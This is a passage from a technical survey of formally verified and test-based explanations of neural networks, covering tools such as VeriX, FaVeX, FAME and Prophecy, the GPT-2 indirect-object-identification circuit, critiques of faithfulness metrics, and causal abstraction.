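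Gomes and colleagues first push simple ranges through the network, and if those prove that a feature can vary without changing the prediction, they skip the exact solver. Ranges too loose to prove this can still show that some neurons must be on or off, which simplifies the solver's problem. This cut explanation times by up to 89%, with the largest reductions on larger networks.

### Limiting how far features can move

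Gomes and colleagues let a free feature take any value in its range. For an image, this would allow each free pixel to be anything from black to white, and few pixels could be free at once. Most tools for image classifiers instead limit the change in each feature to a radius ε, so the domain is the box of inputs with

|xi − vi| ≤ ε for every feature i.

*Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) describes this as trading global validity for a local guarantee. In return, researchers can use existing tools that search for adversarial examples, which are nearby inputs that get a different prediction. In *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva show that any such tool can answer the deletion algorithm's queries, provided the tool is sound and complete and can hold chosen features fixed.

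The meaning of the explanation depends largely on the radius. Within 0.2 of (0.5, −1), the small network always predicts class 1, because that region lies inside the rectangle for which this was proved earlier. The empty set is then sufficient, so the explanation names no features. A very large radius may force nearly every feature into the set.

A small radius also leaves out changes a person would think of first. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the radius is 0.05, a free black pixel can become very dark grey but not white. A proof at this radius does not cover a white stroke drawn through the free background pixels, which might turn a 3 into an 8.

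Features that are irrelevant one by one can matter together. At (0.6, −0.4), the small network predicts class 1 with a margin of 0.92. With a radius of 0.5:

- if only x1 varies, the margin stays at 0.5 or more
- if only x2 varies, it stays at 0.22 or more
- if both vary, they can reach (0.1, 0.1), where the margin is −0.04 and class 2 wins

Freeing both features because each was proved safe to free on its own would give a false explanation. The deletion algorithm avoids this error because each query keeps the previously freed features free. The result depends on the order, since freeing x1 first leaves x2 as the explanation and freeing x2 first leaves x1. Both are correct minimal explanations of the same prediction.

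### VeriX and the pixels behind a digit

Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) applied the deletion algorithm to image classifiers in *VERIX*. Their tool, VeriX, uses the Marabou verifier. They tested it mainly on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and GTSRB, a set of traffic sign photographs.

VeriX chooses the order in which to test pixels by blanking or inverting each one and measuring the effect on the network's confidence. It then tries to free the least influential pixels first. On MNIST, with a radius of 0.05, this produced explanations of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order. Each took about 175 seconds, on a network with just two hidden layers of ten neurons each. On GTSRB, with a radius of only 0.005, the averages were 357 pixels and 854 seconds.

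Wu and colleagues also replaced the complete verifier with DeepPoly, which computes bounds without splitting the problem into cases. The MNIST explanations were still sufficient, but they grew from 181 pixels to 331, and the time fell only to 106 seconds. The GTSRB explanations grew only from 357 pixels to 385, because bounds alone resolve most queries at such a small radius.

Each pixel in a minimal explanation has a counterexample, an image that differs from the original only in that pixel and the free ones but gets a different prediction. The counterexample can show which other class the pixel helps rule out. For a handwritten 1, the network classified the counterexamples for some pixels as an 8, and those for others as a 5 or a 2. Many of these pixels were in the black background, which suggests that the network relies on the absence of white strokes as well as their presence.

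The same method works for networks that output a quantity, with the postcondition that the output changes by no more than a chosen amount. Wu and colleagues tested it on a network that estimates an aircraft's distance from the centreline of a taxiway, using images from a camera on the wing. The explanations included the painted lines and an area of bare tarmac at the bottom of the image. Wu and colleagues think the network needs this area to tell whether the centreline is there. The proof establishes only that the pixels in the explanation are sufficient for the prediction, so this reading is sensible but unproven.

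Wu and colleagues also compared VeriX with Anchors, a faster method that selects segments of an image and gives no proof. Anchors took 13 seconds per MNIST image and selected 495 pixels on average. To test the Anchors explanations, they kept the selected segments and replaced the rest with parts of other images. Over 1,000 replacements per explanation, only 37 of 100 explanations on MNIST and 15 of 100 on GTSRB preserved the prediction every time.

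VeriX gets 100% in this comparison because of its proof, but the proof covers changes of at most 5% or 0.5% of the brightness range. Replacing the background is a much larger change. The test shows that Anchors explanations are often not sufficient in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't show whether VeriX explanations would do better when the background is replaced.

### Freeing pixels in batches

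*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced VeriX+, which saves time by testing many pixels at once. It uses the verifier to check whether half of the pixels can all vary together. If the proof succeeds, they all stay free. If not, VeriX+ splits the batch in two and tries again, down to single pixels if necessary. This is sound because each query covers the whole batch, and it gives the same explanation as testing the pixels one at a time in the same order.

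The number of queries saved depends on how many pixels are free. Two queries are enough if the whole image can vary, but if every pixel is necessary, the failed batch queries add to the total, which can then exceed one query per pixel.

VeriX+ also chooses a better order for checking the pixels. For each pixel, it computes how low the predicted class's score could fall if that pixel alone varied within the radius, and it starts with the pixels that could lower the score least. Within each query, it checks the most likely rival classes first, since a counterexample for any one of them ends the query.

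Together, these changes reduced the average explanation from 569 pixels to 356 and the time from 1,898 seconds to 251 on a convolutional network for GTSRB, with a radius of 0.01. On a convolutional network for MNIST, the time fell from 439 seconds to 42, but the size fell only from 106 pixels to 101. Wu and colleagues suspect that the MNIST explanations were already close to the smallest possible. The averages cover the first 100 test images in each collection, excluding those whose prediction stays the same even when all the pixels can vary within the radius.

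The size of an explanation can help show whether a prediction is correct. On one MNIST network, explanations averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for wrong ones. A simple classifier using explanation size and the network's confidence told correct predictions from wrong ones 82% of the time on MNIST and 73% on GTSRB, compared with 50% for guessing. Explanation size was also better than confidence at detecting images of the wrong kind, such as traffic signs given to a digit classifier.

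### When the verifier runs out of time

On larger networks, many queries reach the time limit. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) measured the effect of this on a standard explanation, using a seven-layer convolutional network with about 230,000 activations and a limit of 60 seconds per query. For MNIST images with a radius of 0.25, the explanations averaged 452 of the 784 pixels and took about four hours. The verifier found no counterexamples. Every pixel in these explanations was included because the verifier could not reach a conclusion about it, so some or even most of the pixels may have been unnecessary.

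Their tool, FaVeX, sorts the features into three groups:

- **Invariants** can all vary together, and the verifier has proved that the prediction holds when they do.
- **Counterfactuals** are features for which the verifier found an input with a different prediction.
- **Unknowns** are features about which it reached no conclusion.

The explanation consists of the counterfactuals and the unknowns. It is sufficient because the proof for the invariants holds those features fixed.

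FaVeX differs from the standard procedure mainly in how it treats a feature after an inconclusive query. The standard procedure fixes the feature again, while FaVeX leaves it free during later queries. This gives the verifier a larger region to search, so it is more likely to find a counterexample. A counterexample ends the query at once, whereas an inconclusive query may run until its time limit.

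With the new definition, the MNIST explanations averaged 457 pixels (207 counterfactuals and 249 unknowns) and took about 4,400 seconds. Both versions used the FaVeX algorithm and the same verifier, so the saving comes from the definition alone. These averages cover only three images, each run on a single Nvidia RTX 6000 or 8000 graphics card, but tests on other networks and images also showed improvements. Over ten MNIST images on a network with about a tenth as many activations, the time fell from 2,690 seconds to 613, and the number of counterfactuals rose from zero to 160. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the larger network's explanations had taken seven hours each and produced no counterfactuals, whereas FaVeX found 467 per image in under two hours.

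The new definition gains counterfactuals but can lose invariants, as De Palma and colleagues' introductory example shows. A small network classifies tumours from nine measurements. With the standard procedure, the verifier finds a counterexample for feature 6, runs out of time on features 7 and 9, and proves that feature 8 can vary. With the new definition, feature 7 stays free to vary after its timeout. The verifier then finds counterexamples for features 8 and 9, so feature 8 moves from the invariants to the counterfactuals.

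De Palma and colleagues consider counterfactuals more important to the prediction than unknowns. But in this example, the standard run had already shown that feature 8 could be left out of a sufficient set. The counterexample for feature 8 may work only because feature 7 varies too. In an explanation with many unknowns, a counterfactual is good evidence that a feature can help change the prediction, but it does not prove that the explanation needs that feature.

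FaVeX also speeds up the queries. It begins with batches of features, as VeriX+ does, but switches permanently to single features once the verifier fails on a batch. To look for a counterexample, it starts from the point that came closest to being one in the previous query and varies only the newly freed feature. It can also reuse the verifier's splits from the previous problem. On a GTSRB network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, these techniques cut the average time from 477 seconds with batch search to 30 seconds, without changing the size of the explanation. On the larger networks, reusing the splits did not help, and most of the improvement on MNIST came from the search for counterexamples.

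The order in which the search considers pixels still affects explanation size at this scale. For the three MNIST images on the largest network, the average explanation ranged from 429 pixels with the VeriX+ order to 552 with one of FaVeX's orders. An explanation that covers more than half of an image, and whose size varies by over 100 pixels with the search order, is a weak guide to which pixels the network needs.

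### A budget for each rival class

FAME, the tool by Boumazouza and colleagues, avoids choosing an order for most of its work. It uses the same kind of straight-line bounds as other verifiers, but it also looks at how much each feature contributes to them. For every rival class i, the bounds give an inequality of the form

score of class i − score of the predicted class ≤ −Bi + sum of cij over all free features j.

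Bi is the lead over rival class i that the bounds guarantee the predicted class when nothing varies. cij is the most that feature j can reduce that lead by moving within the radius. If the sum of cij over the free features is less than Bi for every rival class, all of those features can vary together without changing the prediction. Adding these reductions is safe, unlike combining separate yes-or-no answers, because the inequality holds for every combination of changes in the region.

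The aim is then to free as many features as possible without exceeding any budget. This is a version of the knapsack problem, which involves packing as many items as possible under several weight limits. FAME uses a quick approximation. It calculates what fraction of each budget each feature would use, then picks the feature whose largest fraction is lowest.

In one of the paper's examples, two rival classes have budgets of 10 and 20. Three features have these costs:

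| Feature | Cost for rival 1 | Cost for rival 2 | Largest share of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 40% |
| 2 | 7 | 4 | 70% |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 30% |

FAME frees feature 3 and then feature 1, for total costs of 5 and 11. Feature 2 would raise the first rival's total to 12, over the budget, so it stays fixed for now.

Bounds that cover changes in every feature at once are loose, which leaves small budgets. FAME therefore computes bounds for a smaller region, in which at most m features can vary at the same time, and tries different values of m. After freeing a batch, it recomputes the bounds with that batch free and at most m of the remaining features varying, which often lets it free more features. Once no further batch fits, it tests the remaining features individually.

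Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VeriX+ on four small networks that the VeriX+ developers had trained. The radius was 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for GTSRB, and both tools ran on an Apple M2 Pro processor. They used 100 images from each collection, and the averages cover only those whose predictions could change within the radius.

| Network | VeriX+ features | VeriX+ time | FAME features | FAME time |
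|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 s | 225 | 8.8 s |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 s | 122 | 5.6 s |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 s | 333 | 5.3 s |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 338 | 185 s | 322 | 7.4 s |

FAME was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks and found smaller explanations on three. VeriX+ aims for minimal sets, while FAME stops when its looser bounds can free no more features. FAME can still find a smaller set because an input can have many minimal sets of different sizes, and the one VeriX+ returns depends on the order in which it checks features.

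FAME's largest speedup over VeriX+ is a factor of 25, on the convolutional GTSRB network, but FAME alone doesn't guarantee minimal explanations as VeriX+ does. Boumazouza and colleagues add a final run of VeriX+ to ensure that they are minimal. On the GTSRB network, this run left the average explanation size at 322 but increased the total time from 7.4 to 138 seconds, which reduces the speedup over VeriX+ alone to a factor of about 1.3. For someone who only needs a sufficient set, the relevant time is 7.4 seconds.

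Sizes from different papers are hard to compare even for the same tool. The VeriX+ paper reported an average of 180 pixels for the fully connected MNIST network, while Boumazouza and colleagues got 280 with the same tool, network and radius. The choice of test images may account for some of the difference.

Boumazouza and colleagues also tried FAME on a small CIFAR-10 residual network, in which some connections skip layers. It has far fewer activations than the largest network in the FaVeX tests, but exact methods still ran out of time or memory on it. With a radius of 2/255, a single round of FAME freed only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels. Repeated rounds with recomputed bounds freed 476 on average and took 32 minutes per image on an Nvidia A100.

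The paper gives a lower average, 241 free pixels, for the full procedure with the final individual tests. Those tests can only free more pixels, so the two averages probably cover different sets of images. With either average, the explanation still contains more than half of the image. Without an exact method that can finish on this network, it is unclear how many of those pixels the prediction needs and how many are included only because the bounds are loose.

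## Rules over neuron activations proved to imply an output

A rule over neuron activations can cover thousands of images, whereas a sufficient feature set explains one prediction. The rule has the form "if these neurons are on and those are off, the output has this property", and the neurons it leaves out can be in either state. Like sufficiency, this is an invariance property, but its precondition is about neurons inside the network.

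### A rule for the small network

Suppose that h1 is on and h2 is off.

1. h1 is on only if x1 − x2 is positive, and h2 is off only if x1 + x2 is zero or less.
2. With h2 at zero, the sum inside g1 is 0.5h1, which is positive, and the sum inside g2 is −0.5h1, which is negative. So g1 is on and g2 is off.
3. The margin is 2 × 0.5h1, or x1 − x2. This is positive, so class 1 wins.

No step limits how far the input can be from any example. The rule holds at both (0.5, −1) and (300, −1000), which is far outside the domain.

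The rule needs both conditions. "h1 is on" by itself amounts to the rule that class 1 wins whenever x1 is larger than x2, which fails at (1, 0.8). "h2 is off" by itself fails at (−0.5, 0), where every neuron is off and the two logits tie. With both conditions the rule is true, but it covers only about 58% of the part of the domain where class 1 wins. For example, it does not apply at (1, 0), where class 1 wins with both first-layer neurons on.

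### One region or many

Gopinath and colleagues call this rule an input property. If an input property mentions a neuron, it also fixes the state of every earlier neuron that feeds into that neuron. The inputs that satisfy an input property form a convex region, which means a straight line between any two of them stays inside the region.

Fixing a ReLU neuron as on or off removes the bend in its graph. If all the earlier neurons are fixed, the sum inside the next neuron is a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant. Each on/off condition is then one linear inequality, and a region defined by linear inequalities has flat sides and no dents.

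A layer property fixes the on/off states of neurons in only one inner layer. Each combination of states in the earlier layers corresponds to a convex piece of the input space, and the rule covers the union of these pieces. In the small network, g1 and g2 are both off at (1, 0.5) and at (−0.5, 0), but g2 is on at their midpoint, (0.25, 0.25). The pattern "g1 off and g2 off" therefore does not describe a convex region.

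Layer properties usually cover more inputs. The pattern "g1 on and g2 off" covers every input for which class 1 wins, while the first-layer rule covers 58% of them. But the pattern explains very little, because g1 is the neuron that raises the score of class 1. Gopinath and colleagues warn that a layer too close to the output gives uninteresting rules for this reason.

The same trade-off appeared in a digit classifier with ten layers of ten neurons. One input property for the digit 5 fixed 52 neurons, and only one training image satisfied it. Another fixed 41 neurons, and two training images satisfied it. A layer property for the same digit fixed six neurons in the tenth layer, and 3,075 training images satisfied it.

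Input properties are easier to read when the network has a few inputs with familiar meanings. Gopinath and colleagues proved 3,600 of them for an aircraft collision-avoidance network, taking about a minute each on average, and fitted a box inside each property's input region. In one box, the other aircraft is between 18,821 and 28,766 feet away, almost directly behind and heading the opposite way, and both speeds lie within stated ranges. The network reports "clear of conflict" for every input in that box, which makes sense because the two aircraft are flying apart.

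They also looked for the input features that are sufficient to satisfy a rule. For one layer property, fixing the distance and the two angles was enough, whatever the speeds of the two aircraft. Experts on the system confirmed that this was a valid and new property of the network.

### From recorded activations to a proof

One method for finding an input property starts with a single input and the state of every neuron on that input. It drops the conditions on one layer at a time, starting with the last, and uses a verifier to check each time whether the output property still holds. When a proof fails, it restores that layer's conditions and tries dropping them one neuron at a time. This resembles the deletion algorithm for pixels, but it needs at most one query per layer plus one per neuron in the widest layer. Starting from (0.5, −1), it drops the conditions on g1 and g2, keeps those on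 h1 and h2, and returns the rule derived above.

The other method learns rules from data and leaves the proof until the end. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, turned it into a tool of that name, which works in six steps:

1. Run the network on a dataset and record the activations in one layer, either as on/off states or as exact values. Label each example by whether the output has the property of interest.
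2. Train a decision tree to predict the label from the activations. Each branch of the tree tests one neuron.
3. Extract the pure paths, which are those that end in a group of examples with the same label. The conditions along each path form a candidate rule.
4. Test each candidate on held-out data. Precision is the share of matching inputs that have the property, and recall is the share of inputs with the property that match.
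5. Take the candidate that matches the most training examples and send it to Marabou, the verifier that VeriX also uses. Marabou searches for a counterexample for each rival class in turn.
6. If Marabou finds a counterexample or runs out of time, shrink the region and try again.

Every candidate is 100% precise on the training data, because the tool discards all other paths, but it can still be false for other inputs. The 2019 paper illustrates the method with five inputs to the small network. Only two of them turn h2 off, and the network outputs class 1 for both. The rule "if h2 is off, the output is class 1" is therefore 100% precise on those five points, but it is false at (−0.5, 0).

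Step 5 can be slow. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) proves that checking if-then rules extracted from ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

The shrinking in Step 6 affects what a successful proof means. Even the first attempt covers less than the rule, because Prophecy limits every pixel and every neuron in the layer to the range it found among the matching training images. If that attempt fails, the second sets the layer's activations to those of a single image. The third also sets the pixels to those of that image. The third attempt always succeeds, but it proves only the network's output for one image on which it has already run. A report that Prophecy "proved" a rule is hard to interpret without knowing which attempt succeeded.

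### Two rules for handwritten digits

Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate the tool on an MNIST classifier with two convolutional layers followed by dense layers of 32 and 10 neurons. Two of the tool's rules show how much the results of learning and proof can differ.

| | Rule for the digit 2 | Rule for the digit 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 32 neurons | 10 neurons |
| Matching training images | 917 | 4,332 |
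| Precision in training | 100% | 100% |
| Precision on test images | 94.7% | 100% |
| Recall on test images | 18.4% | 78.2% |
| Rival digits ruled out on the first attempt | 6 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

The learned rule for 2 is only partly proved. Within the ranges of the first attempt, Marabou proved that the score for 2 is higher than the scores for 4 to 9, but it timed out on 0, 1 and 3, so some input in that region might still be labeled 0, 1 or 3. The whole process took 20 minutes.

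The test failures do not settle this. Prophecy learned the rule from images that the network correctly classified as a 2, so a matching test image counts as a failure if the network predicts another digit or if it predicts 2 for an image of something else. Marabou checks only the prediction, so even a complete proof would not show that every matching image is really a 2.

Marabou proved the rule for 5 on the first attempt, in 15 seconds. The proof covers every image whose pixels and last-layer values lie within the ranges of the 4,332 training images. But the last layer has one neuron per digit, and these neurons appear to be the logits. The rule requires the value for 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and limits the values for eight of the other nine digits to 1,778.3 or lower, which is enough to rule those eight out. Only the digit 9, with a limit of 2,664, needs further argument. The rule for 5 therefore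 reveals less about how the network recognises its digit than the rule without a complete proof does.

Rules in earlier layers tend to need many more conditions before they can be proved. In the 2019 work on collision avoidance, Gopinath and colleagues learned a pattern in the fifth of six hidden layers that matched 109,417 of 384,221 inputs, all with the output "clear of conflict". The proof took less than five minutes but succeeded only after two rounds of refinement, with 48 of the layer's 50 neurons constrained.

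The resulting rule made another proof faster. To show that every input in a certain region leads to "clear of conflict", they first proved that every such input produces the pattern, which involves only the first five layers. They then combined this with the proof that the pattern leads to that output. The two steps took seven minutes in total, whereas a direct proof took 31 minutes. A rule can therefore be useful for verification even if a person learns little from reading it.

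### Patterns that cover most images of a digit

In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) used patterns that span all four layers of a larger MNIST network, with 256 neurons per layer. Their pattern for the digit 1 includes each neuron that is in the same state for at least 99% of the training images of a 1. They used Marabou to prove that the network predicts 1 for every input that follows this pattern, with no limit on distance. The pattern holds for 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1 (84%).

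This guarantee differs greatly from the usual one about small changes to an image. The largest radius in the verification competition's MNIST tasks at the time was 0.05, but two images of the same digit always differ by much more than that in at least one pixel. Boxes of that size around the training images therefore contain none of the test images. An activation pattern follows the network's boundaries, so it can include images that look quite different from each other.

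Whether the proof succeeds depends on how strict the pattern is. A pattern that includes only the neurons that behave the same way on every training image of a 1 has fewer conditions and covers 99% of the test images. But it doesn't guarantee the label, because some inputs that match it get a different one, including inputs within 0.2 of a real image of a 1.

*Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (Geng, Wang et al., 2024) instead removes unnecessary conditions by applying the deletion algorithm to neurons. For the digit 1, this reduced the pattern from 745 neurons to 491 and raised its coverage of the test images from 70% to 98.6%. The algorithm took 745 queries, each limited to five minutes. A faster version that frees random groups of neurons needed 27 queries, but it kept 559 neurons and covered 93.7%. Both papers' coverage figures count the images that follow a pattern. The later paper's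 method also accepts proofs that apply only near a reference image, so its figures may overstate how many images a proof covers.

A pattern of 491 neurons is an explanation only in a technical sense. It can serve as a computer-checkable definition of what this network treats as a 1, but nobody can understand 491 conditions on unlabeled neurons. Geng and colleagues leave the meaning of the individual neurons to future work. They also tried the approach on VGG-19, a large image classifier, where the patterns included several hundred neurons or more and could not be verified.

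### Rules supported only by tests

Rules without proofs can still be reliable. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (Formica, Gregis et al., 2025) adapted Prophecy to look for activations that indicate features of an image, such as a circle in a handwritten digit. On MNIST test images, the rules averaged 99.6% precision and 60% recall, with about 23 conditions per rule.

Their study replicates earlier experiments in which such rules did much worse. For a network that detects objects for self-driving cars, rules about pedestrians and vehicles were 100% precise in training but averaged 74% precision on test images. For a network that tracks a runway's centre line, the rule for being on the line had a test precision of 13.5%. A verifier could not have proved or disproved these rules even with unlimited time, because they predict labels that people gave the images, such as "a pedestrian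 is in the picture", which have no definition in terms of the network's inputs or outputs.

In the Prophecy paper's largest experiment, Gopinath and colleagues also tested rules without trying to prove them. They applied the tool to CLIP, a vision-language model that can classify an image by choosing the caption that fits it best. They used 400 images of cars and trucks that CLIP had classified correctly and 97 that it had misclassified, recorded 263,168 activations per image from one layer, and looked for rules that predict whether CLIP is right.

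Both of the rules that Gopinath and colleagues highlight were 100% precise in training. On test images, the rule for correct classifications was 67.0% precise and the rule for errors 36.4%. These results do not support their view that the rules show potential for capturing the logic behind CLIP's behaviour. The reported recall implies that the test set had 100 correct classifications and 49 errors, so predicting a correct classification for every image would have been right 67.1% of the time. The rule for errors matched 11 test images, four of which were errors, close to the share in the whole test set. With 263,168 activations to choose from and only about 350 training images, a decision tree can easily find conditions that separate correct classifications from errors by chance.

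## Circuits and sparse features supported by tests

Experiments on a network give stronger evidence than patterns in its recorded activations, such as the rules for CLIP. In patching, researchers replace some activations with other values, run the rest of the network, and see whether the output changes. They use patching both to find and to test circuits.

### Finding a circuit by patching

A search for a circuit usually has four steps:

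1. Choose a behaviour, a set of inputs that bring it out, and a metric, such as the margin between two logits.
2. Patch one component at a time and record how much the metric changes.
3. Keep the components that make a large difference.
4. Patch everything outside the circuit at once and measure how much of the metric remains.

The last step gives a faithfulness score:

score = 100% × (metric with everything outside the circuit patched) / (metric of the full network)

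In the small network, suppose the proposed circuit is h1 and g1, and patching sets h2 and g2 to zero. At (0.5, −1), h2 and g2 are already zero, so the margin stays at 1.5 and the circuit scores 100%. At (1, 0.8), the circuit's margin is 0.2 but the network's is −0.16. With zero patching, the circuit computes max(0, x1 − x2), which amounts to the false rule that class 1 wins whenever x1 > x2.

The score also depends on the replacement values. If the values of h2 and g2 come from the input (1, 0) instead, h2 becomes 1 and g2 stays at 0. The margin at (0.5, −1) then falls to 1.1, and the same circuit scores 73%.

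### How GPT-2 picks the right name

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described what became the most studied circuit in a language model. The circuit lets GPT-2 small choose the right name to end a sentence, which the paper calls indirect object identification (IOI). For example, the next word after "Mary and John arrived at the shop, and John handed a drink to" should be "Mary".

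GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design used in most language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next one. Each of its 12 layers contains a block of neurons called an MLP and 12 attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

The metric is the logit for the right name minus the logit for the other name. It averages 3.56 over 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, and GPT-2 gives the right name the higher logit in 99.3% of the sentences.

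Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. For each head, they ran the model on a normal sentence but replaced the signal that the head sends directly to the output. The replacement was the signal that the same head sends when the sentence contains three unrelated names. A large drop in the metric meant that the head mattered. They then looked for heads that influence those heads, and continued until they had a circuit of 26 heads. It works in three steps:

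1. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice and pass on the position of its first occurrence.
2. Other heads use this signal to steer attention away from "John".
3. "Name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

They also tested the roles of individual heads. When they simulated a name mover attending fully to a name, that name was among the head's top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

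Disabling all the name movers lowered the metric by 5%, far less than expected, because other heads took over the copying. Wang and colleagues included eight of these backup heads in the circuit.

They judged the result by three criteria:

- A faithful circuit performs the task about as well as the full model. With everything outside the circuit patched, the metric was 0.46 lower than normal, so the circuit kept 87% of it.
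- A complete circuit also responds as the full model does when the same heads are missing from both. This held for random sets of heads and for whole groups such as the name movers. But a search for the worst sets found some that left a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the original metric.
- A minimal circuit has no unnecessary heads. For every head, Wang and colleagues found a situation in which removing it changed the metric by at least 1% of its original value.

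The faithfulness score was not enough to pick out the 26-head circuit. A simpler circuit scored better, coming within 0.1 of the full model's metric, even though it left out the two heads that push against the right answer and the backup heads that take over when the name movers fail.

The explanation also covers only the attention heads. GPT-2 cannot do the task if all the MLPs after the first layer are disabled, and Wang and colleagues left the role of these MLPs for later work.

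### What the 87% depends on

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the same circuit with small changes to the method. Wang and colleagues had described a set of connections between heads but tested it by patching whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead patched individual connections at the circuit's token positions, the median score was well over 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does. This is worrying because patching connections is the test that most closely matches Wang and colleagues' description of the circuit.

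Other choices moved the score too:

- Patching in activations from another sentence gave lower scores than patching in an average over many sentences.
- Patching at every token position, and not only at those outside the circuit, also lowered the score.
- Averaging over more sentences raised it.
- Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave much higher scores than averaging the metric first.

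Some of this sensitivity is reasonable, because different replacement values remove different information. Replacing activations with their average over sentences of the same form removes the information about which name comes next but keeps what the sentences have in common, including the fact that a name comes next. Setting the activations to zero removes both, so a circuit that passes the zero test has to include the parts that determine that the next word is a name.

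Miller and colleagues show that the choice of patching method can change which connections count as part of a circuit. Their example is a tiny transformer whose weights come from a known program for calculating what share of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Patching in activations from another input preserves this information, so the connection is left out of the circuit, whereas patching in zeros destroys it, so the connection is included. Earlier researchers had treated the circuit found with zeros as the correct answer when testing search algorithms that patched in activations from other inputs, and the algorithms appeared to miss parts of it. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of patching to define the correct circuit and to run the algorithms, all three algorithms recovered the circuit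 perfectly.

This does not account for the variation between sentences. With the method held fixed, the middle half of the IOI scores spanned up to 50 percentage points. Some sentences scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's metric is close to zero. An average of 87% is therefore weak evidence of whether the circuit reproduces GPT-2's behaviour on a particular sentence.

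### Testing the algorithm as well as the parts

A faithfulness score tests which components matter, but not whether an explanation of what they do is correct. Causal abstraction tests that explanation. The researcher writes down an algorithm and says which part of the network holds each of its variables. If the explanation is correct, changing a variable in the algorithm should have the same effect as changing the matching part of the network.

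Suppose a network computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs A and B is 1. A researcher proposes that it does this by computing "A or B" and "A and B", then outputting 1 if the "or" is 1 and the "and" is 0. On the input (1, 0), this algorithm outputs 1, but changing the "and" to 1, its value on the input (1, 1), changes the output to 0. To test whether the network behaves the same way, the researcher runs it on (1, 0), sets the supposed "and" neuron to its activation on (1, 1), and checks whether the output becomes 0. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

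Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research, tests a hypothesis about how a network works by swapping in activations from inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is correct, the network should perform as well as before.

Wang and colleagues ran both kinds of check on their claim that certain heads pass on the position of the repeated name and not the name itself. When they patched in the heads' outputs from sentences with the position signal changed, the metric fell almost as much as when they patched the heads that receive the signal. When they changed the name but kept the position, the effect was less than 8% as large. The equally plausible explanation that these heads pass on the name fails this test.

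Full causal scrubbing is often impractical because it treats every path from input to output separately, and Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers.

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) argue that both methods have a gap, because they compare outputs and tend not to check the intermediate steps directly. They propose four axioms. Two require the explanation's intermediate results to match the network's, and two require the network's output to stay the same when a piece of the explanation replaces a piece of the network. Each pair covers both single steps and sequences of steps, since small errors can build up. The axioms allow an error rate ε, which the researcher estimates from a sample of inputs.

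They tried this on a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "a or not b", and up to five variables, so there are 32 ways to set the variables. The network is right 99.76% of the time. According to their explanation, the first layer groups the tokens into clauses, and 34 neurons in the second layer respond to formulas that are true under certain settings of the variables. The network answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is strongly active.

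Palumbo and colleagues described what the 34 neurons do in two ways. In the simple version, each neuron has a list of settings and turns on if any of them makes the formula true. The other version uses decision trees, so a setting can also help turn a neuron off. The table gives upper limits on the error rates at 95% confidence.

| Error | Simple lists | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation gets the state of at least one neuron wrong | 30.9% | 18.2% |
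| Using the explanation in place of the network's first steps changes the answer | 0.3% | 1.3% |

The simple version preserves the answer better but describes the neurons less accurately, so it would score higher on a test based only on outputs.

Researchers still have to make choices when they apply the axioms. To put the explanation's results back into the network, Palumbo and colleagues chose to set the activation of "on" neurons to a high value. Without the high value, the replacement changed up to 13.5% of answers with the simple lists and 24.9% with the trees. They also tested an earlier explanation of a network that adds numbers modulo 113 using sines and cosines. It matched perfectly when they treated intermediate results as equal if they had the same effect on later steps, but when they compared the results rounded to one decimal place, the error limit for one step was 100%.

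These error rates are statistically valid for formulas drawn at random in the same way as the test set. They take much less work to obtain than a proof, but they are not verified invariants, and an explanation with an error rate of 0.3% could be wrong for every formula of some unusual kind.

### Many explanations that pass the same test

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether only one explanation can pass such tests. They trained a network to compute XOR, using two hidden layers of three neurons each so that the network was small enough to check every possible circuit.

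Eighty-five different circuits reproduced the network's answers without error. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations in which every neuron acts as a logic gate. A second search started from two algorithms for XOR and tested where in the network each could be. Both algorithms fit, in a total of 159 placements, all with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

Most of these explanations are incompatible. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both", as in the earlier example, or as "A without B, or B without A". The two algorithms always give the same answer but compute different intermediate values, and an explanation of the network is supposed to identify which one the network uses.

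As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation, and choosing the smallest circuit did not resolve the ambiguity.

This criticism is easy to make of XOR because, apart from noise, it has only four possible inputs, so the tests place few constraints on an explanation. The number of explanations also fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute several logic gates at once, up to about four. A language model has to use its components for many tasks, which could reduce the number further. But a larger network that told handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why it would.

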